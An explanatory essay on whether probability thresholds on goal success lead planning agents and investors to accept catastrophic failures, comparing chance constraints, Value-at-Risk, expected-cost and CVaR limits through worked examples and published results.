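# Whether probability thresholds on goal success create incentives to gamble elsewhere

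## What does it mean to require success with a given probability?

A probability threshold on goal success is a requirement that a plan reach its goal with at least a stated probability, such as 95%. Planners use these requirements when they can't guarantee success, because wheels slip, suppliers deliver late and other drivers swerve. The formal study of the idea goes back to *Chance-Constrained Programming* (Charnes and Cooper, 1959), which presented a new method for planning over time under uncertainty. Finance, robotics and AI planning now have versions of the idea.

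The requirement limits how often a plan may fail, but not how bad the failures may be. If the threshold is 95%, a plan that fails 5% of the time by arriving late satisfies it just as well as a plan that fails 5% of the time by running someone over. An agent that searches hard for the best plan might exploit this by taking extreme risks in the 5% of cases where it is allowed to fail. Whether it would do so depends on what else it is trying to achieve and on the consequences of its failures, and describing these takes more exact terms than "95% reliable".

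### Policies, thresholds and failures

Most of the technical work uses a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of step-by-step choice in which each action leads to the next state with known probabilities. *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Arya, Mora and colleagues, 2026) defines an MDP as a finite set of states, an initial state, a finite set of actions, and a function $P(s,a,s')$ that gives the probability of moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ when the agent takes action $a$. In the paper's running example, an agent on a small grid has to visit three goals in order while an obstacle patrols part of the grid. The agent moves in its intended direction 70% of the time and otherwise slides sideways, left or right with equal probability.

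A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each situation. It may depend on everything that has happened so far, and it may randomise; Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning of Risk-Constrained Policies in Markov Decision Processes*, allow both. Once the agent has settled on a policy $\pi$, only chance remains, so each policy has a definite probability of reaching the goal. A success threshold is the requirement

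$$\Pr\nolimits_\pi(\text{goal}) \ge 1-\delta .$$

The failure allowance, $\delta$, is the highest probability of failure that the threshold permits. For a 95% threshold, $\delta = 0.05$. An allowance of zero is often impossible to meet. Steinmetz, Hoffmann and Buffet (2016) point out in *Goal Probability Analysis in MDP Probabilistic Planning* that many planning problems contain unavoidable dead ends, states from which no sequence of actions leads to the goal.

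One can also write the threshold as a limit on the probability of failure. *A Fully Polynomial Time Approximation Scheme for Constrained MDPs* (Khonji, 2023) counts ending the plan in any non-goal state as a failure, so requiring success with probability at least $1-\delta$ is equivalent to allowing failure with probability at most $\delta$. The requirement is coarse because it treats all failures alike. A rover that stops a metre short of its goal with a flat battery and a rover that ends up at the foot of a cliff each count as one failure.

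The severity of a failure is how bad it is, as distinct from how likely it is. The model of Brázdil and colleagues does not include severity. Its failure states represent catastrophes such as the destruction of the agent. A run earns no more reward after reaching one, and all failure states count as equally bad. This simplification is reasonable if every failure is the loss of the same robot, because counting failures is then the same as counting harm. It is not reasonable if the agent can choose between failures of different severity.

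The tail of a plan is the set of its worst outcomes that together have a stated probability. For example, the 5% tail of a delivery plan is the worst 5% of its deliveries. If fewer than 5% of deliveries fail, the tail includes some successes.

### One number, three uses

Suppose a delivery robot must deliver its parcel with probability at least 0.95 and has three plans, with harm and savings measured in the same unit. The careful plan succeeds 99% of the time and saves nothing, and a failure means a late parcel, with harm 1. The fast plan succeeds 96% of the time and saves 8, and a failure again means a late parcel, with harm 1. The reckless plan succeeds 95% of the time and saves 10, but a failure means a crash, with harm 1,000. All three plans meet the threshold, the reckless one exactly.

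Which plan the robot picks depends on how it uses the success probability. Often the probability is a constraint on the pursuit of a second objective, such as cost, speed or reward. Brázdil and colleagues look for the policy with the highest expected payoff among those whose probability of reaching a failure state stays under a set bound. Khonji's example is an autonomous car that minimises travel time while keeping the probability of a collision below some limit. In the older literature this is called the "E-model". *Some Special P-Models in Chance-Constrained Programming* (Charnes and Kirby, 1965) writes it as maximising an expected value, $E(c^{T}X)$, subject to constraints that must hold with at least certain probabilities. A robot that uses 0.95 in this way, with savings as its second objective, picks the reckless plan, because the threshold permits both plans and the reckless one scores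 higher on savings, ten to eight.

An agent can also maximise the success probability itself, an objective Steinmetz and colleagues call MaxProb. The robot then picks the careful plan, which succeeds 99% of the time. This limits harm here only because the plan that fails least often also fails mildly. If the reckless plan's success rate rose to 99.5% and its crash remained just as harmful, the robot would switch to it, even though its expected harm would be 5, compared with 0.01 for the careful plan.

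The third use is as a standard for "good enough". Goldman (2013), in *Epsilon-Safe Planning*, describes planners that commit to reaching a goal with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, where the user chooses $\varepsilon$. The planner in *A Probabilistic Model of Action for Least-Commitment Planning* (2013) assesses its plan after each refinement and reports success once the probability reaches the threshold. In the worked example, about painting and shipping, the threshold is 0.8, but no plan can exceed 0.7 without steps that gather information and later steps that depend on the result, so the planner has to keep refining.

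Arya and colleagues apply the same kind of test to controllers that large language models write. A model checker, a program that computes probabilities over all possible runs, accepts a controller on the grid if it reaches each goal with probability at least 0.8, takes the goals in the right order with probability at least 0.8, and avoids the moving obstacle on the way to each goal with probability at least 0.7. In their example, one controller fails because it scores 0.793 on an ordering requirement, and its replacement scores 0.822 and is deployed. If the controller already in use passes on a new map, the system keeps it without looking for another.

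A robot that only needs a good enough plan may end up with any of the three, depending on which it finds first. Steinmetz and colleagues, who call this objective AtLeastProb, make the indifference explicit. Their search can stop once it has guaranteed enough probability of success, and for situations it has not worked out by then, the policy contains a "don't care" symbol, which stands for an arbitrary action. The objective neither encourages nor discourages the crash.

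Herbert Simon used "satisficing" to mean accepting any option that is good enough by a stated standard. The term can cause confusion because Charnes and Cooper (1963), in *Deterministic Equivalents for Optimizing and Satisficing under Chance Constraints*, connect it with their "P-model", which maximises a probability. The P-model treats all payoffs above a satisfactory level as equally good and maximises the probability of reaching that level. Charnes and Kirby note that exceeding the level gains nothing, so many different decision rules tie for best.

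### Four ways to limit harm

Write $L$ for the total harm in one run and $d$ for some limit on it. A chance constraint limits the probability of an event, here the event that harm exceeds the limit:

$$\Pr\nolimits_\pi(L > d) \le \delta .$$

The robot's success threshold is the case $d = 0$, since any failure does some harm and a success does none.

Value-at-Risk (VaR), the standard measure in finance, turns this around. It is the loss that a plan exceeds with no more than a stated probability. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, define it as the lowest amount that the loss will not exceed with the chosen probability:

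$$\mathrm{VaR}_\delta(L) = \min\{z : \Pr(L \le z) \ge 1-\delta\}.$$

A limit on VaR and a chance constraint are the same requirement written differently. *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization* (Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev, 2008) states that $\mathrm{VaR}_\delta(L) \le d$ holds exactly when $\Pr(L > d) \le \delta$. (Finance usually labels VaR by its confidence level, so the 5% VaR here is what a bank would call 95% VaR.) How investors behave under VaR limits is therefore evidence about success thresholds in general.

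An expected-cost constraint limits the average over all possible runs:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[L] \le d .$$

Research on safe reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns a policy by trial and error, commonly uses this form because it is mathematically convenient. Lu and Yi (2026) object in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* that an average can stay within its limit while rare runs are very costly, and they describe the chance constraint as the stronger requirement. It is stronger in limiting how often large costs occur, but it does not limit their size. A cap of 1 on expected harm would reject the reckless plan, which the 95% threshold admits. A plan that delivers one parcel in ten late would pass the cap, with an expected harm of 0.1, but break the threshold. So neither requirement implies the other. They coincide if every failure does harm 1, because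 average harm then equals the probability of failure.

Conditional Value-at-Risk (CVaR), also called expected shortfall, is the average loss over the worst stated fraction of cases. With $v$ for the VaR and $p$ for the probability of a loss greater than $v$,

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\delta(L) = \frac{1}{\delta}\Big(p\,\mathbb{E}[L \mid L > v] + (\delta - p)\,v\Big).$$

The second term matters when losses are discrete. If only 1% of deliveries fail, the worst 5% must include another 4% that succeeded. Rockafellar and Uryasev first defined CVaR for continuous losses, and *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* extends it to discrete ones like the robot's. Křetínský and Meggendorfer (2018), in *Conditional Value-at-Risk for Reachability and Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes*, describe CVaR as answering the question "What to expect in the bad cases?"

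For the robot the four measures come out as follows.

| Plan | Success | Harm of a failure | Saving | 5% VaR | Expected harm | 5% CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 99% | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.2 |
| Fast | 96% | 1 | 8 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.8 |
| Reckless | 95% | 1,000 | 10 | 0 | 50 | 1,000 |

The last column is the average harm in the 5% tail. It is $0.01 \times 1 / 0.05 = 0.2$ for the careful plan and $0.04 \times 1 / 0.05 = 0.8$ for the fast plan. For the reckless plan, crashes fill the whole tail, so the average is the harm of a crash, which is 1.

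Neither the success threshold nor the VaR distinguishes between the three plans, and this would be true even if the crash did a million units of harm. (The reckless plan is exactly on the boundary, so another common definition of VaR, which Křetínský and Meggendorfer mention, would give it a VaR of 1,000. At a success rate of 95.1%, both definitions give zero.) Sarykalin and colleagues describe the financial counterpart, a trader who sells options far from the current price without holding anything to cover them. The trader usually keeps the premium, but occasionally the market moves a long way and causes an enormous loss, which VaR may not reflect.

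They also see an advantage in disregarding extreme losses. Such losses are hard to estimate, so a measure that ignores them is statistically more stable. For example, a delivery firm can count its late parcels, but it can only guess at the harm from a crash it has never had.

### Creating an incentive or failing to remove one

The 95% threshold in the table did not make the robot gamble. Without it, the robot would still pick the reckless plan, because the robot maximises savings and that plan saves the most. A constraint is binding if it changes what the agent does because the agent would otherwise break it. The 95% threshold is not binding in this example, but a 96% threshold would have been, and the robot would have taken the fast plan.

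If the robot also cares about harm and maximises savings minus expected harm, the careful plan scores −0.01, the fast plan 7.96 and the reckless plan −40. This robot picks the fast plan, again with or without the 95% threshold. The two robots differ in whether harm from a crash lowers their score. Sarykalin and colleagues make a similar observation about people. A trader may prefer a VaR limit because he does not pay large losses out of his own pocket and can move to another firm if he loses his job, while the owner, who has to cover those losses, will probably prefer CVaR. The trader has a form of limited liability, in which the decision-maker keeps the gains but bears losses only up to a fixed amount.

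A success threshold may create the incentive to gamble or only fail to prevent it. We can tell which by comparing the agent's choices with and without the threshold, keeping its available plans and second objective the same. If the agent would take the catastrophic risk either way, the threshold has only failed to prevent the gamble, and removing the threshold would not help. If adding the threshold moves the agent from a plan that fails mildly to one that fails more severely, the threshold has created the incentive. This can happen only if the threshold rules out the plan the agent would otherwise choose and the agent's favorite among the remaining plans fails more severely.

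## When does a success threshold reward gambling?

A success threshold affects an agent's choices much as a fixed bonus for success would. The agent gives up some of its second objective to get the bonus, but it gets no extra reward for making its failures less severe. Whether it gambles depends on what its second objective rewards, how much control it has over its failures, and how hard the threshold is to reach.

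### The threshold as a bonus

Let $v$ be the agent's score on its second objective, such as money saved. The agent solves

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi[v]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \Pr\nolimits_\pi(\text{success})\ge 1-\delta .$$

The usual way to analyse such a problem is to replace the constraint with a price, called a Lagrange multiplier. Here the price is a bonus of $\lambda$ points for each success, and the agent maximises

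$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[v+\lambda\,\mathbf{1}(\text{success})\big],$$

where $\mathbf{1}(\text{success})$ is 1 if the run succeeds and 0 if it fails. Suppose some plan maximises this total and succeeds with probability exactly $1-\delta$. Any other plan that meets the threshold succeeds at least as often, so it collects at least as much bonus. Its total is no higher, so its average $v$ cannot be higher either, and the first plan is also the best one under the threshold. Basak and Shapiro, in *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management*, use this argument in a proof about investors with VaR limits. They add a fixed amount to the investor's utility whenever final wealth reaches the required floor.

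The delivery robot picks the fast plan under a 96% threshold. It also picks the fast plan with no threshold and a bonus of 250 per success, because that plan scores 248 and the careful and reckless plans each score 247.5.

The equivalence can fail if the agent has to choose a single plan. If the fast plan saved 7 instead of 8, it would still be the best single plan under a 96% threshold, but no bonus would make the robot choose it. A robot that can randomise does better by following the reckless plan three times out of four and the careful plan the rest of the time, which gives a 96% success rate and an average saving of 7.5. So a threshold that rules out the reckless plan on its own can still allow it as part of a mixture. If the agent can randomise, a suitable bonus exists for every threshold that some plan's success probability exceeds.

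For agents that learn by trial and error, the match is only partly established. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, 2019) studies an agent that maximises reward while staying in a set of safe states with probability at least $1-\delta$. It replaces this requirement with one on the average share of time the agent spends in safe states. For that version, it shows that bonuses and probability requirements produce the same trade-offs between reward and safety, although finding the bonus that matches a given probability is hard. *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that the optimal policy for the bonus version may not solve the constrained problem. It also interprets the multiplier as a measure of how hard the constraint is to satisfy.

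Economists have a similar result about people who care about reaching a target. *Aspiration Level, Probability of Success and Failure, and Expected Utility* (Diecidue and Van De Ven, 2008) adds the overall probabilities of success and failure to the standard model of choice under risk. This is equivalent to using a utility function that jumps at the target, and the size of the jump corresponds to $\lambda$.

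The bonus is zero for every failure, so only $v$ matters when the agent compares two ways of failing. If $v$ is money saved, the agent prefers a crash to a late delivery even if the crash saves only slightly more.

### Where the failures fall

Suppose a courier company has to deliver medicine to a mountain village on at least 95% of days, and otherwise wants to spend as little as possible. It sees the weather before deciding whether to go, and it can guarantee a delivery by paying for the right vehicle.

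| Weather | Probability | Cost of delivering | Contribution to average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 0.90 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Rain | 0.05 | 4 | 0.20 |
| Snow | 0.03 | 10 | 0.30 |
| Storm | 0.02 | 50 | 1.00 |

Delivering every day costs 2.4 on average. The company may skip 5% of days, and it saves the most by skipping the most expensive ones. Snow days and storm days together make up exactly 5%, so the company skips them all, and its average cost falls to 1.1. Any bonus between 4 and 10 per delivery would have the same effect, because the company would pay 1 or 4 to collect it but not 10 or 50.

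The company uses up its failure allowance, even though it could deliver every day, because failing is cheaper. It also chooses to fail on the days when delivery costs the most. And it ignores how much a missed delivery harms the village, because that harm is not part of its costs. If the village has no other source of medicine during a storm, people might die because of a missed delivery, but the company still saves 50 by not delivering.

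The threshold does not cause the storm failures, since without it the company would spend nothing and never deliver. But raising the threshold is a poor way to prevent them, because the company restores the cheapest deliveries first. At 98% it delivers in snow but still abandons every delivery during storms, and even at 99% it abandons half of those.

In *Quantile Hedging*, Föllmer and Leukert prove the general rule. Their investor has promised a payment that depends on the market and wants to set aside as little capital as possible while covering it with a given probability. They solve this problem with the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a statistical result about finding the best test for a given error rate. The investor ranks outcomes by the cost of covering them per unit of probability, then leaves the most expensive ones uncovered until their total probability reaches the allowed chance of failure.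 Basak and Shapiro's investors follow the same rule over a continuous range of market outcomes.

In Föllmer and Leukert's numerical example, the investor has sold a call option, which obliges the seller to pay the amount by which a share price ends above a fixed level. Accepting a 1% chance of failure cuts the capital required to 75% of the full amount, a 5% chance to 49%, and a 10% chance to 33%. The cheapest plan fails when the share price ends very high, which is when the seller owes the most, and it then leaves the seller with nothing towards the payment.

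Success doesn't always take the most resources in the situations where failure does the most harm, though. If the share's expected growth is high enough relative to its volatility, Föllmer and Leukert's investor fails in a middle range of prices and covers the very highest ones, because those are then cheap to cover relative to how often they occur. An agent facing a threshold lets failures fall where success takes the most resources relative to how likely the situation is. This produces catastrophes only when failure also does the most harm in those situations, as with the village in a storm.

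### What the argument assumes

The argument that a threshold leads to catastrophic risk-taking has four premises: the agent has a second objective, riskier failures score better on that objective, the objective ignores how severe a failure is, and the agent can influence how it fails. If any one of these is false, the incentive can disappear.

A courier company that ignored cost and wanted only to deliver as often as possible would go out in all four kinds of weather. If it just wanted to reach 95%, it might skip the storms, but only by accident.

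A second objective can also favour mild failures. Suppose the delivery robot is meant to save battery power, and driving slowly uses less of it. A slow robot is sometimes late, but its collisions are gentle. It will use up its whole failure allowance on late parcels, and if its owner loosens the threshold, it will drive even more slowly.

To drop the third premise, suppose that a missed delivery does harm worth 2 on most days and 100 in a storm, and that the company counts this harm as a cost. It now delivers in storms, because delivering costs 50 and missing the delivery would cost 100. It uses its allowance for missed deliveries on snowy days and some rainy ones, when skipping a delivery saves more than the harm it does. A limit on the size of losses works similarly. *Comparison of Various Risk Measures for an Optimal Portfolio* (Meral, 2019) describes an investor who limits the average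 amount by which wealth falls short of a floor, which mathematically penalizes each unit of shortfall. In the worst markets, this investor keeps some insurance and ends up with more than an investor who has no limit.

The fourth premise fails if the company has to decide the night before without a forecast, because it can then only skip days at random. Skipping 5% of them lowers its average cost from 2.4 to 2.28, and the village misses a storm delivery on one day in 1,000 instead of one day in 50. The premise can also hold partly. A company with a rough forecast could avoid some storms, and the placement effect gets stronger as its foresight improves.

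### Rewarded for catastrophe, or indifferent to it

An agent that ignores severity may gain nothing from a catastrophe. The reckless plan saves money because the robot drives fast. Crashing adds nothing to the savings, so the robot is indifferent to it. But if the owner had insured the robot for more than it was worth and the payout counted as savings, the robot would score higher by crashing than by arriving late, and would have a reason to use its failure allowance on crashes.

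Suppose someone offers the robot a free bumper that turns every crash into a late delivery. The indifferent robot might or might not accept it, but the insured robot would refuse because it would lose the payout. If the bumper cost one cent, the indifferent robot would refuse it too, so indifference does not make an agent safe.

Indifference is easier to correct, however. A small penalty for crashing is enough to make the indifferent robot buy a cheap bumper, whereas the insured robot needs a penalty larger than its payout. But to make the indifferent robot abandon the reckless plan, the penalty has to exceed 40 per crash, because that plan saves 2 more than the fast plan and crashes 5% of the time.

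### When success itself is hard to reach

Counting severity does not help if every plan that meets the threshold is dangerous. The standard example is a gambler who has 1 unit of money, needs 8, and can only make even-money bets. Siegrist's *How to Gamble If You Must* compares two strategies for her, drawing on a book by Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage. In timid play, she bets one unit each time. In bold play, she bets everything she has, or just enough to reach the target if that is less.

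Let $p$ be the chance of winning each bet and $q=1-p$. Bold play needs three wins in a row, from 1 to 2 to 4 to 8, so it succeeds with probability $p^3$. Unit bets succeed with probability

$$\frac{(q/p)-1}{(q/p)^8-1}.$$

| Chance of winning each bet | Bold play | Unit bets |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 9.1% | 5.6% |
| 55% | 16.6% | 22.8% |

The order reverses because of the total amount the gambler stakes. She ends with either 8 units or nothing, so her chance of success is her average final fortune divided by 8. At 45%, she loses an average of 0.1 for each unit staked, so she does best by staking as little as possible. She stakes 2.71 units on average with bold play and 5.53 with unit bets. At 55%, she gains an average of 0.1 for each unit staked, so the longer game with unit bets is better.

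Dubins and Savage proved that no strategy beats bold play when the odds are against the gambler. Schweinsberg (2018), in *Improving on bold play when the gambler is restricted*, reviews this result and later ones. Ross showed that betting one unit at a time is optimal when the odds are favourable and bets must be in whole units. Schweinsberg also proves that if a casino caps the stake at an irrational fraction of the target, a gambler facing bad odds can sometimes improve on bold play by staking slightly less than the maximum.

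Now suppose the gambler wants to keep as much money as she can on average, and may walk away. With a 45% chance of winning each bet, she makes none and keeps her unit. If she must have at least a 9% chance of reaching 8 units, she has to stake everything on each bet, because any other plan in whole units succeeds at most 8.6% of the time. She then loses all her money about 91% of the time. The threshold causes her to gamble even though she counts every loss in full.

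High thresholds such as 95% can have the same effect as a 9% target. Suppose the robot's reckless plan succeeded 99.5% of the time and its careful plan 99%. A 99.2% threshold would then require the robot to choose the reckless plan, even if it counted all the harm from its crashes.

With favourable odds, a high threshold can reward caution. Siegrist shows that a gambler who may bet as little as she likes can make success as close to certain as she wants. If she has a 55% chance of winning each bet, bets of one-fifteenth of a unit turn 1 unit into 8 about 95.1% of the time. But small bets take time, and *How to Gamble If You're In a Hurry* (2011) considers gamblers who want the best chance of reaching a goal by a fixed deadline. To turn 1 unit into 8 in only three bets, she has to double her money each time, so she must play boldly even at 55%.

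People who care about crossing a threshold can switch between boldness and caution in a similar way. Alaoui and Penta (2022), in *Attitudes Towards Success and Failure*, define failure avoidance as the attitude of someone who takes risks when failure is likely but avoids them when success is likely. They relate such models to "gambling for survival", an idea from political science. For example, suppose someone needs €100 and can either take a gamble that pays €80 or €120, or accept the gamble's average value in cash. If the chance of €120 is 25%, the average is €90, which is too little, so she gambles. If the chance is 75%, the average is €110, and she takes the cash.

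Efforts to make a system more reliable can also make it more vulnerable to costly failures, as Hashimoto, Stedinger and Loucks (1982) point out in *Reliability, Resiliency, and Vulnerability Criteria For Water Resource System Performance Evaluation*. Replacing several small, unreliable wastewater plants with one well-run regional plant may reduce the number of breakdowns, but each breakdown then affects far more wastewater. Levees that hold back small floods encourage people to build behind them, so a flood that breaks a levee does more damage. In these cases, pursuing reliability makes failures more severe, through the system's design or other people's response to it, even though nobody is exploiting a failure allowance.

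### When no plan meets the threshold

At 45%, no strategy gives the gambler a 10% chance of reaching 8 units, so the constrained problem has no solution and the threshold does not determine what she should do. Other settings have similar limits. Basak and Shapiro give an upper bound on the wealth floor that an investor can require, and Paternain and colleagues note that there may be no policy that satisfies their safety constraints.

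What an agent does in this situation depends on its design. If it reports that it cannot meet the requirement and stops, the gambler keeps her unit. If it keeps refining its plan until the plan passes the threshold, it never finishes. It could also get as close to the threshold as possible. Föllmer and Leukert take this approach for an investor with too little capital, who maximises the probability of covering the payment with the money available. For the gambler this means bold play, which has a 91% chance of losing everything, even though she could never meet the requirement.

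A learning agent can end up with the same behaviour without anyone choosing it. Methods like that of Paternain and colleagues adjust the bonus during training, raising it while the agent falls short of the requirement. If the requirement is impossible, the bonus keeps growing, and the second objective, including any harm the designers counted in it, matters less and less. The agent then approaches the policy with the highest probability of success, however severe that policy's failures are.

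## What do investors under a Value-at-Risk limit do in the worst states?

In Basak and Shapiro's model, a risk-averse investor under a VaR limit loses more in the worst market conditions than she would with no limit. This happens even though she counts every loss in full, unlike the delivery robot, which took the reckless plan because a crash did not lower its score.

### The investor's problem

The investor starts with wealth $W_0$, trades continuously in a safe bond and one or more stocks, and cares about her wealth $W$ on a fixed final date. She solves

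$$\max_W\ \mathbb{E}[u(W)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \Pr(W\ge F)\ge 1-\alpha,\qquad \mathbb{E}[\xi W]\le W_0 .$$

Here $F$ is a floor on her wealth, and $\alpha$ is the usual symbol in finance for the failure allowance. Her utility $u$ rises with wealth, but each extra unit of wealth adds less utility than the one before. As her wealth approaches zero, the utility gained from an extra unit grows without limit, so she has a strong reason to avoid ruin.

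The last condition is her budget, which uses state prices. A state is one complete way the market can turn out, and the state price $\xi$ is the cost of a claim that pays 1 unit in that state and nothing otherwise, divided by the state's probability. Suppose a boom and a slump are equally likely, and a claim on 1 unit costs 0.30 for the boom and 0.65 for the slump. The state prices are then 0.6 and 1.3. The slump claim costs more because money is scarcer in a slump. In Basak and Shapiro's model of the whole economy, state prices are likewise high when output and share prices are low.

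Basak and Shapiro also assume a complete market, where the investor can buy or construct a claim on any state. She can therefore choose her final wealth separately for each state, as long as the total cost stays within her budget. If $\alpha=1$, the limit has no effect. If $\alpha=0$, she has to stay above the floor in every state, and they call her a portfolio insurer.

### Which states she insures

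Their Proposition 1 gives the best plan:

$$W=\begin{cases} I(y\xi) & \text{if } \xi<\xi_1,\\ F & \text{if } \xi_1\le\xi<\xi_2,\\ I(y\xi) & \text{if } \xi\ge\xi_2 .\end{cases}$$

$I(x)$ is the level of wealth at which one more unit is worth $x$ to the investor, and $y$ is a number that makes the plan cost exactly $W_0$. In good states, where $\xi$ is low, she follows the same rule as an investor with no limit. In middle states, that rule would leave her below the floor, so she buys enough insurance to finish exactly on it. In the worst states, where $\xi$ is above the cutoff $\xi_2$, she buys no such insurance. The probability that $\xi$ exceeds $\xi_2$ is exactly $\alpha$.

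Basak and Shapiro illustrate this with an investor who has logarithmic utility, initial wealth of 1, a one-year horizon, and a 1% allowed chance of finishing below a floor of 0.9. The interest rate is 5%, and the cutoffs are 0.99 and 2.23. By their formulas, she finishes above the floor 62% of the time, exactly at it 37% of the time, and below it 1% of the time. Without the limit, she would finish below the floor 28% of the time.

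At the second cutoff, the investor's final wealth drops straight from 0.90 to 0.40. Finishing at 0.85 would cost almost as much as finishing at 0.90 and would still count as a failure.

Paying for the insurance makes the worst losses larger. In the example, she holds about 11% less than an unconstrained investor in every good state and every abandoned state. Money left in an abandoned state does nothing to satisfy the limit, so she moves some of it to the states where it helps. She isn't trying for a larger gain, since she has less in the good states too.

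The set of abandoned states does not depend on her preferences. As with the bonus for success described earlier, reaching the floor is worth the same fixed amount to her in every state. What it costs her in other respects, in units of utility, is

$$C(\xi)=\big[u(I(y\xi))-y\xi I(y\xi)\big]-\big[u(F)-y\xi F\big].$$

The net utility she loses by meeting the floor in a state rises with the state price whenever she would otherwise finish below the floor, because its slope is $y\,(F-I(y\xi))$. This holds for any utility function, so she abandons the most expensive states first, as the courier company did. Investors with different risk aversion or wealth abandon the same states if the limit binds for all of them. They differ only in how much wealth they keep in those states.

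This assumes that her utility depends only on her wealth. An investor who expected to lose her job in a slump might value money more then, and so choose differently.

### How much larger the losses are

Proposition 2 makes the claim about severity exact, for investors with constant relative risk aversion in a market where the interest rate and the reward for bearing risk are constant. Let $w$ be her wealth just beyond the drop, which is 0.40 in the example. The expected shortfall below $w$,

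$$\mathbb{E}\big[(w-W)\,\mathbf{1}(W\le w)\big],$$

is at least as large with the VaR limit as without it, and so is the same quantity weighted by state prices. In the example, the constrained investor finishes below 0.40 in 1% of cases, and the unconstrained investor in a little under 0.5%.

The increase is modest, however. Basak and Shapiro compare losses relative to the floor across the abandoned states, for failure allowances of 1% to 5%, horizons of three months to a year and three degrees of risk aversion. Losses under the VaR limit are 101% to 110% of the unconstrained investor's, and 108% in the example. The limit also reduces ordinary losses. Measured at state prices, the investor's total expected shortfall below the floor falls from 8.6% of her initial wealth to 1.4%.

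Judged by investors' choices with and without it, the limit therefore creates a harm, but a small one in these cases. A regulator who cares about all shortfalls would still want the limit, while one who mainly fears the worst 1% of outcomes would prefer no limit to this one.

The limit also changes how she trades before the final date. While conditions are fairly good, she holds less stock than an unconstrained investor, to protect the floor. As the market approaches the boundary of the abandoned region, she starts to hold more. Under Basak and Shapiro's formula, the peak halfway through the year is about 1.75 times the unconstrained share of wealth. She needs 0.90 if the market recovers, but has planned for 0.40 or less if it gets worse. Her portfolio must be very sensitive to the market for a small difference in the market to produce such different amounts. This resembles the gambler's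 bold play, but it is rare. In the example, she holds more stock than an unconstrained investor at mid-year in less than 1% of cases.

As conditions worsen within the abandoned region, reaching the floor becomes too expensive to attempt, and the investor's stock holdings return to what they would be without the limit. Her behaviour departs further from the unconstrained case when the allowed probability of failure is lower, the floor is higher or the final date is closer.

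### Limiting the expected loss instead

Basak and Shapiro propose replacing the limit on the probability of a loss with a limit on its expected size, measured at state prices:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\xi\,(F-W)\,\mathbf{1}(W\le F)\big]\le\varepsilon .$$

The investor again follows her usual rule in good states and keeps her wealth at the floor in intermediate ones. In the worst states, she now partially insures herself. An extra unit of wealth there costs her $\xi$ but also reduces the measured loss by $\xi$, which makes the limit easier to meet. This acts like a discount on wealth in those states, so she buys more of it.

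This leaves her with at least as much in the worst states as she would have with no limit. If the discounted price were higher than the price an unconstrained investor effectively faces, the full price, which applies in good states, would be higher still, and she would have less than the unconstrained investor in every state. That is impossible because both investors spend their whole budget.

The table shows the example under both limits, with $\varepsilon$ set at 1% of initial wealth. I calculated the entries from Basak and Shapiro's formulas.

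| | No limit | VaR limit | Expected-loss limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final wealth in a good state ($\xi=0.5$) | 2.00 | 1.79 | 1.77 |
| Final wealth in a middling state ($\xi=1.5$) | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Final wealth in a very bad state ($\xi=2.5$) | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.66 |
| Chance of finishing below 0.9 | 28% | 1% | 3.3% |
| Expected shortfall in the worst 1% of states, at state prices | 1.31% | 1.42% | 0.67% |

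The Value-at-Risk limit and the expected-loss limit cost the investor about the same in good states. The expected-loss limit allows more frequent failures, but leaves her with far more when the market does worst. Her final wealth also has no sudden drop under the expected-loss limit, so she never holds a larger share of stock than an unconstrained investor would.

Basak and Shapiro find that in many realistic cases, losses in the worst states under the VaR limit are 200% to 1,000% of those under the expected-loss limit. These figures compare the two limits with each other, so they don't measure the damage done by VaR. In the example, the VaR investor loses 2.13 times as much in the worst 1% of states as the investor with the expected-loss limit, but an investor with no limit also loses 1.97 times as much as that investor, so most of the gap is due to the protection that the expected-loss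 limit adds.

### When the investor has limited liability

The results change if someone else bears the worst losses. *Non-concave optimal investment with Value-at-Risk constraint* (2018) studies a life insurer that promises its policyholders a guaranteed payment and a share of any surplus. The shareholders choose the investments and receive what is left. If the insurer can't cover the guarantee, the policyholders take whatever remains and the shareholders get nothing.

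Without regulation, the shareholders leave no money in the worst states, because it would go to the policyholders and the shareholders would have to give up profit in better states to provide it. A VaR limit forces them to cover the policyholders' guarantee in more states. Fewer states then end with no money, though some still do, and the policyholders are better off.

The numerical examples measure each side's benefit as the guaranteed sum that side would value equally. When policyholders supply 90% of the capital, the strictest VaR limit helps them most, and their largest gain is more than three times what the shareholders lose in that case. When policyholders supply 30% or less, the limit doesn't bind, so it changes nothing.

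This is the reverse of Basak and Shapiro's result because the two kinds of investor treat the worst states differently when there is no limit. Basak and Shapiro's investor keeps some wealth in those states, and the limit gives her a reason to move it to other states. The insurer's shareholders already keep nothing in the worst states, so the limit can't reduce their wealth there.

An expected-loss limit loses its advantage over a VaR limit when a firm cares only about its surplus over its debts. In *On the equivalence between Value-at-Risk and Expected Shortfall in non-concave optimization*, Chen, Stadje and Zhang (2020) find that the expected-loss limit, as Basak and Shapiro define it, leads such a firm to the same strategy as a VaR limit. Both limits make default less likely, but under both the firm has nothing left when it defaults. Having more assets in a bad state, but still too few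 to cover the debt, would help the creditors but not the shareholders. The firm therefore meets the limit by covering its debts in full in some bad states and keeping nothing in the others.

### Checking the limit continuously

Basak and Shapiro's limit applies to the investor's plan as a whole, and nobody checks it again as the market moves, whereas banks recalculate VaR daily or weekly. Cuoco, He and Isaenko (2004), in *Optimal Dynamic Trading Strategies with Risk Limits*, apply the limit at every moment and call the earlier conclusions "incorrect" under this rule. In the later journal version, they write more mildly that the earlier concerns do not apply. Their investor always takes less risk than an unconstrained one and is less likely to suffer extreme losses.

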